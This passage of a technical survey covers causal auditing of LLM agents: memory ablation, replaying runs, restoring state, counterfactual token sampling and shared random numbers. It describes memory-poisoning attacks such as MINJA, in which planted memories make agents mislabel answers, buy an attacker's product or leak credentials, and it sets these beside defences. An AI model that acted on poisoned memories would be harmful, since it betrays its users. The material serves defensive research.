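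If deleting a memory from the store changes nothing, the memory may therefore have no influence, or the retriever may never have returned it. When Behnam and Wang randomly changed which memories were in the store, the retrieved context stayed the same 52.2% of the time. To address this, they reserve a few places in the context for randomly chosen memories. With two reserved places over 90 rounds, for example, each of 32 memories appears five or six times, so the researcher can compare outcomes with and without it. Reserving places raised the AUROC for distinguishing needed memories from the rest from 0.54 to 0.66. When they estimated a memory's effect on one particular question, the AUROC for that question was 0.78, but no way of averaging over past questions predicted a memory's value for new ones. An auditor who shows that a note caused one refund should therefore be careful about predicting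 its effect on later requests.

The delay between writing a memory and acting on it causes other problems. The auditor needs the store as it was when the agent acted, because newer records would change the retrieval ranking. Deleting the original record may leave copies of its content elsewhere, for instance in a summary the agent wrote later. Labels that persist between sessions can help find these copies.

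*Is this machine playing?* (2026) avoids the problem of copies by removing a piece of knowledge everywhere it is stored. In the study, 13 agents spent 30 hours in a world of blocks and kept notes in memory files. Almost all of them discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produces extra blocks. The researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files, then ran the edited and intact agents five times on each of four goals. The average number of towers built fell from six to two, the most the 12 starting blocks allow. Scores on the other three goals did not change, so the edit probably did not damage the agent's memory in general.

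### Relevance and influence

Retrievers rank records by relevance, which is a poor guide to how much a record influences the agent's actions. *Jacobian-Causal Memory Control for Persistent Memory in Language Model Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent writing a compliance recommendation. A memory about pricing may be relevant to the request but push the agent towards cutting costs when it should be cautious.

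Agents also leave many relevant records unused. *Delivered, Not Used* covers 8,000 software-repair runs with three memory systems. Most of the records that reached the agent were irrelevant to its task, and the agent did not use 51–80% of the relevant ones, depending on the system. The agents solved almost the same share of tasks as agents without memory, but this overall result does not show how memories affected individual runs. Of the runs that a memory helped, 23.2% still failed, and 5 of the 16 runs that a memory harmed still succeeded.

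A judge model reached these verdicts by reading the logs, with access to the correct repair. For each record, the judge compared the text with what the agent could already see, then looked for signs that the agent used it in later steps. This catches cases where the agent had already planned the action. But nobody reran the agent without the record, so the judge may credit a memory for something the agent would have done anyway.

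Guan, Zhao and Deng (2026), in *Decision-Aware Memory Cards*, try to rank files and memories by influence instead of similarity, and also rely on a judge. The judge describes what the agent would do with and without a record and estimates, from 0 to 1, how much the action would change. It similarly estimates necessity, benefit and risk, and a fixed formula combines the estimates. One version is called "CausalRerank", although Guan and colleagues state that no randomised intervention identifies these effects. On 50 software repairs, it ranked a correct file first 78% of the time, compared with 58% for keyword search. This is a useful improvement in search, but no agent acted on the files, so the test can't show whether the estimates of influence were right.

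### The Bridge Evidence experiment

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) tested an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B that answered 1,000 HotpotQA questions, searching Wikipedia up to four times per question and reading up to ten passages per search. They removed each passage the agent had read from that search's results, one at a time, and let the agent continue from there with the other passages still in place. After excluding runs that ended in a single turn, they had 23,322 observations.

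To answer one question, an agent must find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search returns a passage that identifies the governor as Linda Lingle but doesn't mention her party, so the passage alone can't answer the question. The agent then searches for her name and finds the party. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call such a passage bridge evidence because its value lies in the search it makes possible.

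They compare two measures of a passage's usefulness. For static usefulness, a model answers the question once with only that passage and once with nothing, and the measure is the improvement in the answer. For usefulness to the agent, they compare the original run with the run after the deletion:

- $\Delta_{\text{answer}}$ is the loss in answer quality, measured by word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.
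- $\Delta_{\text{query}}$ is the loss in the quality of the next search, measured by how highly it ranks the passages needed for the answer, also from 0 to 1.
- $\Delta_{\text{turns}}$ is the number of extra turns the agent takes.

They rescale each part to run from 0 to 1 and add them up. With the ranges they observed, the score is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{answer}} + 1}{2} + \frac{\Delta_{\text{query}} + 1}{2} + \frac{\Delta_{\text{turns}} + 2}{5}$$

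Deleting a passage scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4 if it changes nothing, and any higher score counts as evidence that the passage helped the agent.

| | Deletion score above 1.4 | Deletion score 1.4 or below |
|---|---|---|
| Passage improved the standalone answer | 1.12% | 2.18% |
| Passage did not improve it | 35.72% | 60.98% |

The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.026, which is close to zero. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that about a third of the passages looked useless on their own but were essential to the agent's search.

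### Influence or noise?

The 35.72% share of bridge passages adds little to the correlation, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out. Only 3.30% of passages improved the standalone answer, and 36.85% had a deletion score above 1.4. If the two measures were unrelated, 0.967 × 0.3685, or 35.63%, of passages would be bridge passages. They consider a second comparison stronger, in which search-engine scores replace the standalone answers. The share there was 27.16%, but the same calculation gives 27.05%, so this is also about what unrelated measures would produce.

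The measures could be unrelated because a passage's standalone value doesn't predict what an agent needs, or because the deletion score is mostly noise. The averages don't rule out noise. Deleting a passage improved the answer by 0.02 on average and the next search by 0.05, and it added 0.13 turns. The median change was zero on all three. Individual changes in answer quality were much larger, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Either a mixture of helpful and distracting passages or random differences between runs would produce this pattern.

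Rerunning the agent without any deletion would help separate these explanations. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report no such reruns. They turned off random sampling and used identical hardware, but acknowledge that this does not make a language model exactly repeatable. If 30% of unedited reruns had also scored above 1.4, deletion would account for only about 7 of the 37 points. Even with a perfectly repeatable model, removing any passage could change a close decision. Deleting passages on unrelated subjects would show how often this happens. Without these controls, nobody can tell how many of the 8,331 bridge passages mattered because of their content.

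The score also counts extra turns as harm. If removing a passage leads to one extra turn, that adds 0.2, which is enough to classify the passage as helpful even if the agent gives the same answer without it. If the answer also improved by 0.3, the score would fall by only 0.15, so the passage would still count as helpful. But an agent that searches once more and finds a better answer has not been harmed. It would be safer to report the three parts of the score separately, with the change in the answer first.

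The observations are not fully independent, because all the deletions for one question are compared with the same original run. If that run happened to be unusually short, most deletions for that question would appear to add turns.

Another experiment tested whether bridge passages work by supplying names for the next search. Names concentrated in passages from the articles needed for the answer appeared in the next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in other passages. This fits the explanation, but an agent is likely to search for such names anyway, and some of them may already be in the question. In a more direct comparison, which used a stricter cutoff of 1.6, names from bridge passages appeared in the next query less often (3.2%) than names from passages classed as useless on both measures (4.5%).

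Even the governor example is not clear-cut, because Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also say that the agent read at the first step that Lingle was Hawaii's first Republican governor since 1962. If so, the agent had another source for her name and had already read her party affiliation. Bridge evidence is still plausible, but the experiment does not show that a third of passages work this way.

### ConMem: testing a memory before storing it

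A user asks an agent to suggest a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague, and the agent stores the memory "user is strictly vegetarian". Three weeks later, the user asks for a steakhouse for a birthday, and the agent refuses to suggest one. In *ConMem*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) try to catch such mistaken memories before the agent stores them.

ConMem writes three possible future requests for each candidate memory. The memory should help with the first, make no difference to the second, and be tempting but risky to use in the third. The model answers each request once with the memory and once without it. One judge picks the better answer without knowing which was written with the memory. A second judge sees the memory and decides whether it changed the answer, and whether the change was useful, unnecessary or risky. For example, helpful use on the first request scores 1 point, while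 risky use on the third scores -1.5. ConMem stores the memory if the average score is positive and rejects it if the average is negative. If the average is zero, a third judge decides whether to store it.

On 1,079 test cases with decisions made by users, ConMem was right 75.16% of the time, while storing everything would have been right in 72.2% of cases. ConMem kept 89% of the memories that users wanted stored, but rejected only 39% of those they didn't. A simpler method adapted from MemoryBank rejected 70% of the unwanted memories but kept only 66% of the wanted ones. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, ConMem's accuracy rose to 77.85%, and it rejected 55% of the unwanted memories.

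ConMem intervenes on the memory by generating one answer with it and one without. But with only one answer per version, the two can differ by chance. Accuracy fell to 55.05% without the second judge, which suggests that many differences in quality had little to do with the memory. The attribution therefore depends heavily on a model's assessment of what caused the difference.

ConMem also puts the memory directly into the context, so it measures the text's influence once the agent sees it. The decision about the store depends on both this influence and how often the memory will be retrieved. A risky memory that the retriever will rarely return may matter less than a mildly unhelpful one that appears in every conversation.

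### MemAudit: finding the record behind a harmful action

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, start from an agent that has already done something harmful. For each retrieved memory $m_i$, they remove it, repeat the task and calculate

$$\text{influence}(m_i) = h(q, y) - h(q, y_{-i})$$

where $y$ is the agent's original response to request $q$, $y_{-i}$ is its response without the memory, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Fixed rules determine harm, so this score does not depend on a judge's opinion.

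MemAudit also builds a consistency graph of the whole store, linking memories with similar content. A language model trained to detect contradictions then finds records that conflict with their neighbours. MemAudit ranks the records, giving 60% of the weight to influence and 40% to inconsistency, and deletes those at the top.

Tan and colleagues tested it against MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user gets the agent to store malicious memories. In one version, the word "food" in a question makes the agent give the wrong answer label. In the other, a shopping agent that is asked for a toothbrush buys the product the attacker chose.

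| GPT-4o, attack success | Questions | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| After deleting the same number of memories at random | 74.0% | 87.3% |
| After an audit using influence only | 32.0% | 48.3% |
| After an audit using inconsistency only | 46.0% | 47.2% |
| After an audit using both | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The combination worked as long as malicious memories were rare. For questions, attacks never succeeded when malicious memories made up 20% of the store, but 60% succeeded when they made up 25%. For shopping, the success rate rose from zero at 15% to 86.7% at 24%. Once malicious memories are common, removing any one of them changes little, and they no longer look inconsistent because they agree with each other.

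The influence scores also measure different things in the two settings. For questions, the log identifies the retrieved memories, so the auditor can remove one from the logged context. For shopping, MemAudit runs the retriever again after each removal, so when one malicious record is removed, the retriever can return a second in its place, which makes the first look harmless.

When the agent used GPT-4o to answer questions, attack success after the audit was 34% with a weight of 40%, zero with 60%, and 29% with 80%. Tan and colleagues audited and retested the agent on the same tasks, so these results don't show whether a weight of 60% would work on new ones. They also don't show whether deleting the suspected records harmed the agent's work on unrelated requests.

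### DriftGuard: predicting influence while the agent runs

MemAudit's reruns are too slow to check every memory before an agent acts. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs the interventions in advance and trains a model to predict their results.

One way to test a memory's influence is to restore the agent to its state before an action and let it continue twice, once with its original memories and once with one of them rewritten. The rewrite removes suspected harmful instructions but keeps the useful facts. In one example, an airline-booking agent retrieves a suspicious-looking but harmless memory and a routine-looking one that contains an attacker's payment address. Only rewriting the second memory prevents the agent from leaking the user's credentials.

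Each comparison produces four yes-or-no labels: whether the next action changed, whether a successful attack disappeared, whether a rule violation disappeared, and whether a failed task succeeded. Pan and colleagues repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result for each label. They then train a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the labels from the request, the memories and the run so far. While the agent works, DriftGuard rewrites any memory whose highest predicted probability reaches a threshold.

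In three test sets, DriftGuard found 67%, 73% and 55% of the memories that had a harmful influence or affected the next action. The agent was GPT-5.6 Luna, and the threshold was set to flag 10% of harmless memories. Claude Opus 5, given examples and asked to rank the memories, found 53%, 56% and 40%. But such memories are rare. They made up about 4% of the third set, so fewer than one in five memories flagged there would have had an effect.

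The predictions still work well as a defence. On Mem2ActBench, a test of how agents use memories in their tool calls, Pan and colleagues planted memories that take effect only when a certain topic comes up. The DriftGuard defence cut the success rate of these attacks from 77% to 3% and raised the share of tasks completed from 11.5% to 56%. It added about 1.5 seconds per task, while running the interventions directly took about 20 times as long.

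The threshold on that benchmark was only 3.3%. A low threshold makes sense for a defence, because rewriting a harmless memory usually does little harm, but a flag at that level is weak evidence that the memory would have changed anything. Pan and colleagues changed only one memory at a time when creating the training labels, and they acknowledge that DriftGuard therefore does not capture interactions between memories. An auditor investigating after the event could use its predictions to choose which memories to test first, then rewrite those memories and run the agent again.

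## Replaying a run from an earlier step

Most of the tests described so far measure how an edit changes the agent's next action, so they can miss an input that acts through several steps. Suppose the shop's agent reads the note about praise at step 1, writes a plan to close the ticket with a refund at step 2, checks the customer's payment details at step 3, and pays at step 4. Deleting the note just before step 4 leaves the plan in place, so the test measures only the note's direct effect, which is close to zero.

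In a replay, the auditor returns to step 1, deletes the note and lets the agent continue. The agent writes a new plan and chooses new tool calls, so comparing the endings of the original run and the replay measures the note's total effect. However, every later step involves new random draws, and the auditor has to restore the agent's environment to its state at step 1. A one-step test mostly avoids both difficulties.

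### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's open-source tool, Causal Agent Replay, treats a run as a causal model. Each action depends on the context and on chance, each observation depends on the action, and the outcome depends on the whole run:

$$\tau = [H_1, (a_1, o_1), (a_2, o_2), \dots, (a_n, o_n), y]$$

Here $y$ is a score between 0 and 1 from a function the auditor supplies. For example, $y$ could be 1 if the agent paid the refund and 0 if it didn't. Shah prefers a fixed rule like this to a judge model, which would add its own errors.

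The auditor can intervene at any step in five ways, after which the agent makes all the later decisions again.

| Intervention | Example in the refund case |
|---|---|
| Redraw the action | Let the agent choose again from the same context |
| Force an action | Make the agent send a delivery estimate |
| Replace an observation | Return an order record that shows the parcel as delivered |
| Edit the context | Delete the note about praise |
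| Swap the model | Let a different model take over from this step |

Redrawing changes none of the inputs. It measures how much the outcome depended on the choice the agent made at that step, which helps the auditor decide where to try the other four.

The result of forcing a different action depends on which alternative the auditor picks. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, restore an agent's tools to the same state twice, run the original action in one copy and an alternative in the other, and have the same model finish both. If the two actions are equally useful, the original gets no credit, even if the agent needed one of them to succeed. The researchers also draw the alternative without looking at the original action, because otherwise the standard of comparison could shift with the action and make a bad decision look good.

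Since the agent's choices are random, Shah repeats each intervention many times and reports the share of bad outcomes with a confidence interval. If 4 of 20 reruns end in a refund, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% interval of 8% to 42% by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. Shah also reports a confidence interval for the difference from the original run.

### Why an irrelevant step can seem to matter

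Suppose a run has three steps: the agent looks up the order, chooses between a refund and a delivery estimate, and writes a polite message. It chooses the refund 70% of the time, regardless of how it worded the lookup. It chose the refund in the original run. The auditor then resamples each step in turn.

| Step redrawn | Steps the agent repeats | Refund rate | Change from the original run |
|---|---|---|---|
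| 1. Lookup | 1, 2 and 3 | 70% | −30 points |
| 2. Choice | 2 and 3 | 70% | −30 points |
| 3. Message | 3 | 100% | 0 |

Only step 2 matters, but step 1 appears to have the same effect because redrawing step 1 makes the agent repeat step 2. Mahale's four-step chain showed the same problem.

To see where the extra effect comes from, let $V_k$ be the probability of a bad outcome if the first $k$ steps stay as they were and the agent redraws the rest. Redrawing step $k$ preserves only the first $k-1$ steps. If the original run ended badly, so that $V_n = 1$, the effect of redrawing step $k$ is

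$$E_k = 1 - V_{k-1} = \sum_{j=k}^{n} (V_j - V_{j-1})$$

Each term in the sum is the amount by which one step raised the risk, so $E_k$ includes the contributions of step $k$ and every later step. In the example, $V_0$ and $V_1$ are 0.70, and $V_2$ and $V_3$ are 1, so only step 2 raised the risk.

Suppose step $L$ is the last step with a nonzero effect. Redrawing later steps doesn't change the outcome, so $V_L = 1$, but $V_{L-1}$ is below 1. The bad outcome was avoidable until step $L$ made it certain, so Shah calls this step the point of commitment. He picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which here is step 2. In his own test on a synthetic three-step run, this rule correctly identified the middle step as decisive.

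### A late step that could have corrected the error

The rule is less helpful when the agent can still correct an early mistake late in the run. Suppose the agent misreads "ten days" in the policy as "two days" in 10% of runs. It then always drafts a wrongful refund, and a final review catches the mistake 20% of the time. In the run under investigation, the review missed it.

| Step | Risk of a wrongful refund before the step | Risk after it | Effect of redrawing the step |
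|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent misreads the policy | 8% | 80% | 92 points |
| 2. Agent drafts the refund | 80% | 80% | 20 points |
| 3. Review misses the mistake | 80% | 100% | 20 points |

The rule picks the review, which is correct if the auditor wants to know when the agent last had a chance to avoid the refund. But the misreading raised the risk by 72 points and the review raised it by only 20, so a developer who wants to fix the original fault should start with the misreading. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark that uses replay to score diagnoses, also distinguishes an effective intervention from the earliest cause. Reporting the risk before and after every step would show both the original fault and the last chance to avoid the refund.

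The step the rule picks also depends on the number of reruns. With ten reruns per step and a simple bootstrap interval (one made by repeatedly resampling the results), at least four reruns must avoid the refund for the interval to exclude zero. That is unlikely for steps 2 and 3, so the rule would pick the misreading about 77% of the time. With 50 reruns per step, it would pick the review 99% of the time. Given enough data, the rule picks the last step with even a small chance of rescue, so an auditor should decide beforehand how large an effect has to be to count. Shah also offers Shapley values for failures that several steps cause together.

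### What has to be restored

The auditor can easily restore the context by cutting off the saved text at the chosen step. The files, databases and running programs that the agent has changed are harder to restore.

To replay a run from an earlier step, files and running programs have to be restored together. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that restoring only the files leaves a running program with the contents of newer files in its memory, while restoring only the program leaves it working with files that have changed since its state was saved. The paper's system saves both between actions and, when restoring, puts the files back before the program resumes.

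DeltaBox saves only what changed since the previous checkpoint. On software-repair tasks, it restored a state in 1.86 milliseconds on average, compared with 425 and 644 milliseconds for two existing systems. Copying the files, restarting the agent and re-executing every earlier action took 14.2 seconds. At DeltaBox's speed, restoring the state adds almost nothing to the time a replay takes, most of which is spent on model calls.

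An auditor doesn't always need a snapshot of running programs. *TenonAgent* (2026) rebuilds an agent's environment from saved files if each action runs as a new process, finishes completely, and stores everything that later actions need in designated folders. This doesn't work for an agent that keeps a Python session open between steps, because the session's variables exist only in memory.

Restoring a database can fail without an error message. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored AppWorld's database files, the software kept using a copy it had cached in memory. They noticed only because they had compared the restored contents with the saved ones.

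The auditor can also rebuild a state by repeating the recorded actions from the start. Min and colleagues did this at 590 points in AppWorld runs and checked that both versions of each comparison had repeated the same list of actions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that this check doesn't cover the state the actions produced. If a tool sometimes fails at random, the same actions can produce different states.

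### Changing the text but not the world

After restoring the state, the auditor can edit the text and let the agent continue, but this makes sense only if the edited history could have led to that state. If the agent has misread the policy but hasn't yet acted on the misreading, the auditor can correct it, because nothing outside the context has changed. Once the agent has paid, the corrected history no longer matches the shop's accounts (the off-support case described earlier), so the auditor has to go back to a point before the payment or change both the history and the accounts.

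Replacing an observation can create a contradiction later in the run. Suppose the auditor changes the result of the order lookup to "delivered" but leaves the database alone. If the agent looks up the order again, it learns that the parcel is still in transit. A one-step test ends before a second lookup, but in a replay the auditor has to edit the database as well.

Even when the edited history could have happened, a replay that keeps the world fixed leaves out part of an input's effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe the result as a controlled direct effect of what the agent reads. For example, an early note may have led the agent to change files. If the auditor deletes the note but keeps the changed files, the comparison does not measure any influence the note had through those files.

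### Identical snapshots with different futures

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether a snapshot that looks complete reproduces a run. They saved 24 states from AgentCE-Bench, a set of simulated tool tasks in which tools can fail at random. A fixed script replaced the language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. They restored each state into new processes and confirmed with a cryptographic hash that all the saved data matched.

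| Comparison | States that differed, 5% tool failures | States that differed, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Five restored copies with each other | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the live run, after also restoring the random stream's position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The software decided which tool calls would fail by using a sequence of random numbers fixed by a starting value called a seed. The live run had already used some of these numbers by the time of the snapshot. The restored copies had the same seed but started again from the beginning of the sequence, so they matched each other but not the live run. Unrelated random numbers would have produced about 11 and 20 differences, so the restored copies were hardly closer to the live run than that.

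The hash could not reveal the problem because it covered only the snapshot, which didn't include the stream's position. In a separate test, the hash detected all 45 changes that the researchers made to the saved data. Rebuilding the state by repeating the recorded actions with the same seed also worked in all 24 cases, because this used up the same random numbers.

Checking only the final results would have missed all these differences, because the script retried failed calls and ended with the same grade every time. Nobody has measured how much such differences would change the behaviour of a real agent, which may give up or choose another tool after a failure.

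### Replay certificates

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who uses replay to attribute an action to an agent's history should report a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run when the history is unedited. The reference should be the live run or a separate rebuild from the start, because restored copies can share the same mistake. The auditor sets the required rate in advance and reports any failed attempts to restore a state.

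How closely a restored run must match the original depends on what the auditor wants to claim. A claim about what this particular run would have done requires exact replay, meaning the restored run matches the reference run at every step when both use the same random numbers. For a claim about how often the agent would issue a refund, the restored and live versions only need to issue refunds at similar rates, within a margin set beforehand. The auditor should also plant a known difference to check that the comparison detects it.

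A certificate covers only the behaviour that the auditor tested. If the test script never opened the shop's email system, a perfect score is no evidence that the emails were restored correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no earlier replay method that reported a measured certificate. Causal Agent Replay comes closest. In it, Shah proposes reporting how often replayed actions match the originals, but gives no figure.

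An auditor without a certificate can still run the edited and unedited versions from the same restored copy, and the difference between them is a valid result for that copy. The auditor needs the certificate to show that the result also applies to the original run.

### What usually happens and what this run would have done

Replaying the refund 100 times without the note shows how often the agent would issue a refund in that situation, but not whether this particular refund would have happened. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) follows Pearl in placing these two questions at different levels of causal reasoning. How often the agent would issue a refund is a question about an intervention. Whether this refund would have happened is a question about a counterfactual, and answering it requires the same random noise that produced the original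 run.

To make that noise explicit, they describe the model's choice of each token as

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_v \,[\ell(v) + g(v)]$$

where $\ell(v)$ is the model's score for token $v$ in the current context and $g(v)$ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution. The token with the highest total wins. This procedure reproduces the model's usual probabilities exactly, but now an auditor can change the context, which changes $\ell$, and keep $g$ the same.

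Suppose the agent chooses between "refund" and "estimate" with a single random draw. With the note, 70 of 100 possible draws produce a refund, and without it 20 do. Under this procedure, those 20 are all among the 70. So if the agent issued a refund with the note, there is a 71% chance (50 of 70) that it would not have issued one without it.

A different sampler with the same rates can give another answer. For example, a sampler could list the more likely option first and then draw a number between 0 and 1. With the note, "refund" is listed first and is chosen if the number is below 0.7. Without the note, "estimate" is listed first, and "refund" is chosen only if the number is above 0.8. No number produces a refund in both cases, so the note was necessary for 100% of the refunds, compared with 71% under the previous sampler. These are the two ends of the range that Tian and Pearl's bounds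 gave for the note, and we can't decide between them without knowing how the sampler works.

If the company knows its sampler and saved the noise, an auditor can calculate what the run would have done. Without the saved noise, Ravfogel and colleagues draw noise values consistent with the original text, which gives a range of possible alternatives. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same sampler and describes its counterfactual stability, which means that if an edit makes the original token more likely relative to an alternative, the rerun can't switch to that alternative. An edit that only strengthens the case for a refund therefore can't turn a refund into an estimate. But if the real system used another sampler, the answer depends on an assumption that reruns can't check.

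A developer deciding whether to delete the note only needs the rates. The second question matters more in a dispute about one customer's refund.

### Reusing the random draws

Keeping the noise also helps with the question about rates, because it removes differences that are due only to luck. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the variance of an effect estimated from $M$ pairs of runs:

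$$\text{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\text{Var}(Y_1) + \text{Var}(Y_0) - 2\,\text{Cov}(Y_1, Y_0)\right)$$

Here $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are the outcomes of the two versions. If both versions use the same random numbers, their outcomes tend to agree, so the covariance is positive and the variance of the difference falls. This reduction is greatest when the effect is small. To estimate the order lookup's two-point effect on refunds with a standard error of one point, the auditor needed about 4,300 independent draws in each condition. If one shared draw decided each pair, about 200 pairs would be enough.

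Using the same seed for both runs is not enough to give each event the same random number in both. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a simulated epidemic in which a placebo vaccine requires one extra random draw per person. The placebo does nothing, but the extra draws shift the sequence, so every later event gets a different number. A plan that is one word longer has the same effect in an agent's run. To prevent this, Buffalo and colleagues attach each random number to a named event, so the event gets the same number in both runs even if one run has extra events before it.

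In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) apply this to agents that answer questions by searching. They label each random number with its run, turn, line and position in the line, so later turns still get the original numbers when an edit changes the length of an earlier one. They compared each method's estimates with averages from 128 reruns per decision to measure how often the estimates showed a helpful decision as harmful, or the reverse.

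| Random numbers in the later steps | Correlation between paired outcomes | Estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.02 | 20.4% |
| One seed for the whole run | 0.29 | 14.8% |
| Labelled by turn, line and position | 0.57 | 6.9% |

This also removes the false effect in the three-step example. If the auditor redraws the lookup but keeps the noise at step 2, the agent chooses the refund again, and the lookup correctly scores zero. But a step that matters can also score zero on one run if its influences cancel out, as in Mahale's chain, so the auditor still needs several runs.

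Tools and environments have random elements too. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) compared alternative continuations of an agent's run in the survival game Craftax. Giving every continuation the same random game events reduced the spread between their results by about 69%. An auditor who doesn't control for those events could easily mistake their effects for effects of the agent's first move.

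In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) built a simulated back office where an agent can look up orders and issue refunds. Each possible tool fault has a label made from the tool, the record and the number of earlier attempts, so rewording a request doesn't change whether the tool fails. The runs can still diverge, for instance if the agent waits out a rate limit in one and keeps calling the tool in another.

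Surio and colleagues' method works best when tools return the same result for the same request. When the researchers randomly replaced 30% of the retrieved passages, the correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.36. The estimates were still correct on average but noisier.

### Counterfactuals about meaning

Reusing the noise for each token can produce strange results when the same token means different things in two contexts. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an adventure game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If the bear is replaced with a lion and option 2 is now to face the animal, reusing the token noise makes the agent more likely to pick option 2, even though it was cautious with the bear.

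They therefore carry over the meaning of the action instead of its wording. The auditor first chooses a description that makes sense in both contexts, here whether the action is cautious or courageous. The method then has three steps:

1. Infer which values of the noise behind this description fit the observed action. The agent hid, so the auditor keeps the values that fit caution.
2. Apply that noise in the new context to find how likely a cautious action is there.
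3. Divide this probability among the available actions according to how likely the model is to choose each one.

For example, suppose the model facing the lion would normally choose options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and options 1 and 3 are cautious. If the second step sets the chance of caution at 0.8, options 1 and 3 split that 0.8 in their original ratio of 3 to 2. The new probabilities for options 1, 2 and 3 are 0.48, 0.20 and 0.32. Pona and colleagues prove that averaging such answers over all possible noise gives the model's ordinary probabilities in the new context. The method needs only samples from the model, not its internal scores.

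They tested their method on short biographies written by GPT-2 XL, after altering the model to write about women instead of men. Ideally, the person's profession would stay the same, but it changed in 4% of cases with their method and in 40% with token-level counterfactuals. This difference is less impressive than it looks, because they had chosen the profession as the description to carry over. For agents making decisions in a game, they present only selected examples.

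In the refund case, the auditor might classify actions as compensating the customer or only informing them. If an edit removed the refund tool but left a voucher tool, the method would make a voucher more likely, because the agent had originally chosen to compensate. Another auditor might classify the same actions by cost and get a different result. Because the result depends on the categories as well as on the agent, an auditor should choose the categories before seeing the results.

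### Models on someone else's servers

Many agents run on hosted models, so the auditor can't control the noise or the hardware. Turning off random sampling doesn't make these models repeatable. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a provider processes several customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic. Rounding then produces slightly different scores for the same request. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) adds that providers sometimes update a model or its software without notice.

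*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the differences on several types of hardware and found that they were negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. This range, which includes the refund rates of 20% and 70%, matters most to an auditor.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model identical requests with the same seed. They could compare four pairs of responses, and none matched, while a model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34 calls. Four pairs is a very small sample, and they couldn't rule out that the service had ignored the seed. They also found that one different response changes the context of every later call. In their test, 52 of 56 regenerated calls had already diverged from the original run.

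The auditor can avoid some of this by taking the steps before the edit from the log instead of generating them again. After the edit, an auditor using a hosted model can usually answer only the question about rates. *Belief-State Engine* recommends keeping the same model version where possible and running both sides of a comparison on the same day. Alternating edited and unedited runs would help further, because a change in the provider's software would then affect both about equally. Shah found that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed was enough for exact replay.

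### Actions that cannot be undone

An auditor can always truncate the context to an earlier step, but some of the agent's effects on the world are permanent. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes.

| Class | What happens on going back | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing to undo | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible | An exact undo exists | Creating a file, setting a flag |
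| Compensable | A further action can partly make up for it | Sending an email, booking a ticket |
| Irreversible | No acceptable remedy exists | Settling a payment, deleting the only copy of some data |

Compensating for an action doesn't restore the earlier state, even if it may satisfy a customer. After the agent sends a wrong email and then a correction, the recipient has read both, and their next reply may mention the mistake.

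Replaying such actions can also do new harm. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns that a system that restarts and repeats its earlier steps can duplicate payments or messages. Replaying the refund fifty times with live tools could cost the shop up to 4,200 euros. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back an agent's actions.

Shah therefore leaves real tools with side effects out of scope and uses simulated ones. A simulated tool can return the logged results up to the edit, but afterwards the agent may make calls that weren't in the original run. If it asks the warehouse for a delivery date, the log contains no answer, and any answer the auditor invents becomes another input to the agent's decision. A test copy of the shop's systems, with data from the day of the refund, would be better.

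The auditor can block the refund payment, count the attempted call as the outcome, and end the replay there. This works if the auditor only wants to know whether the agent would try to pay. If the agent might have noticed the mistake afterwards and cancelled the payment, the replay has to continue, and the simulated payment system has to respond as the real one would.

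## When several inputs act together

An input can look unimportant because another input would have been enough to cause the action without it. An input can also look decisive even though it would have had no effect on its own. Two invented versions of the refund example, each with a memory M and a ticket sentence T, show these problems.

In the redundant version, the memory is the note about praise for quick refunds, and the ticket sentence is "Last time you refunded me straight away". Either one alone pushes the agent towards a refund. In the joint version, the memory is a note that loyalty club members get a refund for any delay, and the ticket sentence identifies the customer as a member. Neither has any effect without the other. The rest of the context stays the same throughout.

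| Present in the context | Refund probability, redundant version | Refund probability, joint version |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Memory only | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Ticket sentence only | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In both versions, the two inputs together raise the probability by 0.80. In the redundant version, the leave-one-out effects are 0.10 each, so they add up to only 0.20. In the joint version, they are 0.80 each, so they add up to 1.60, twice the combined effect.

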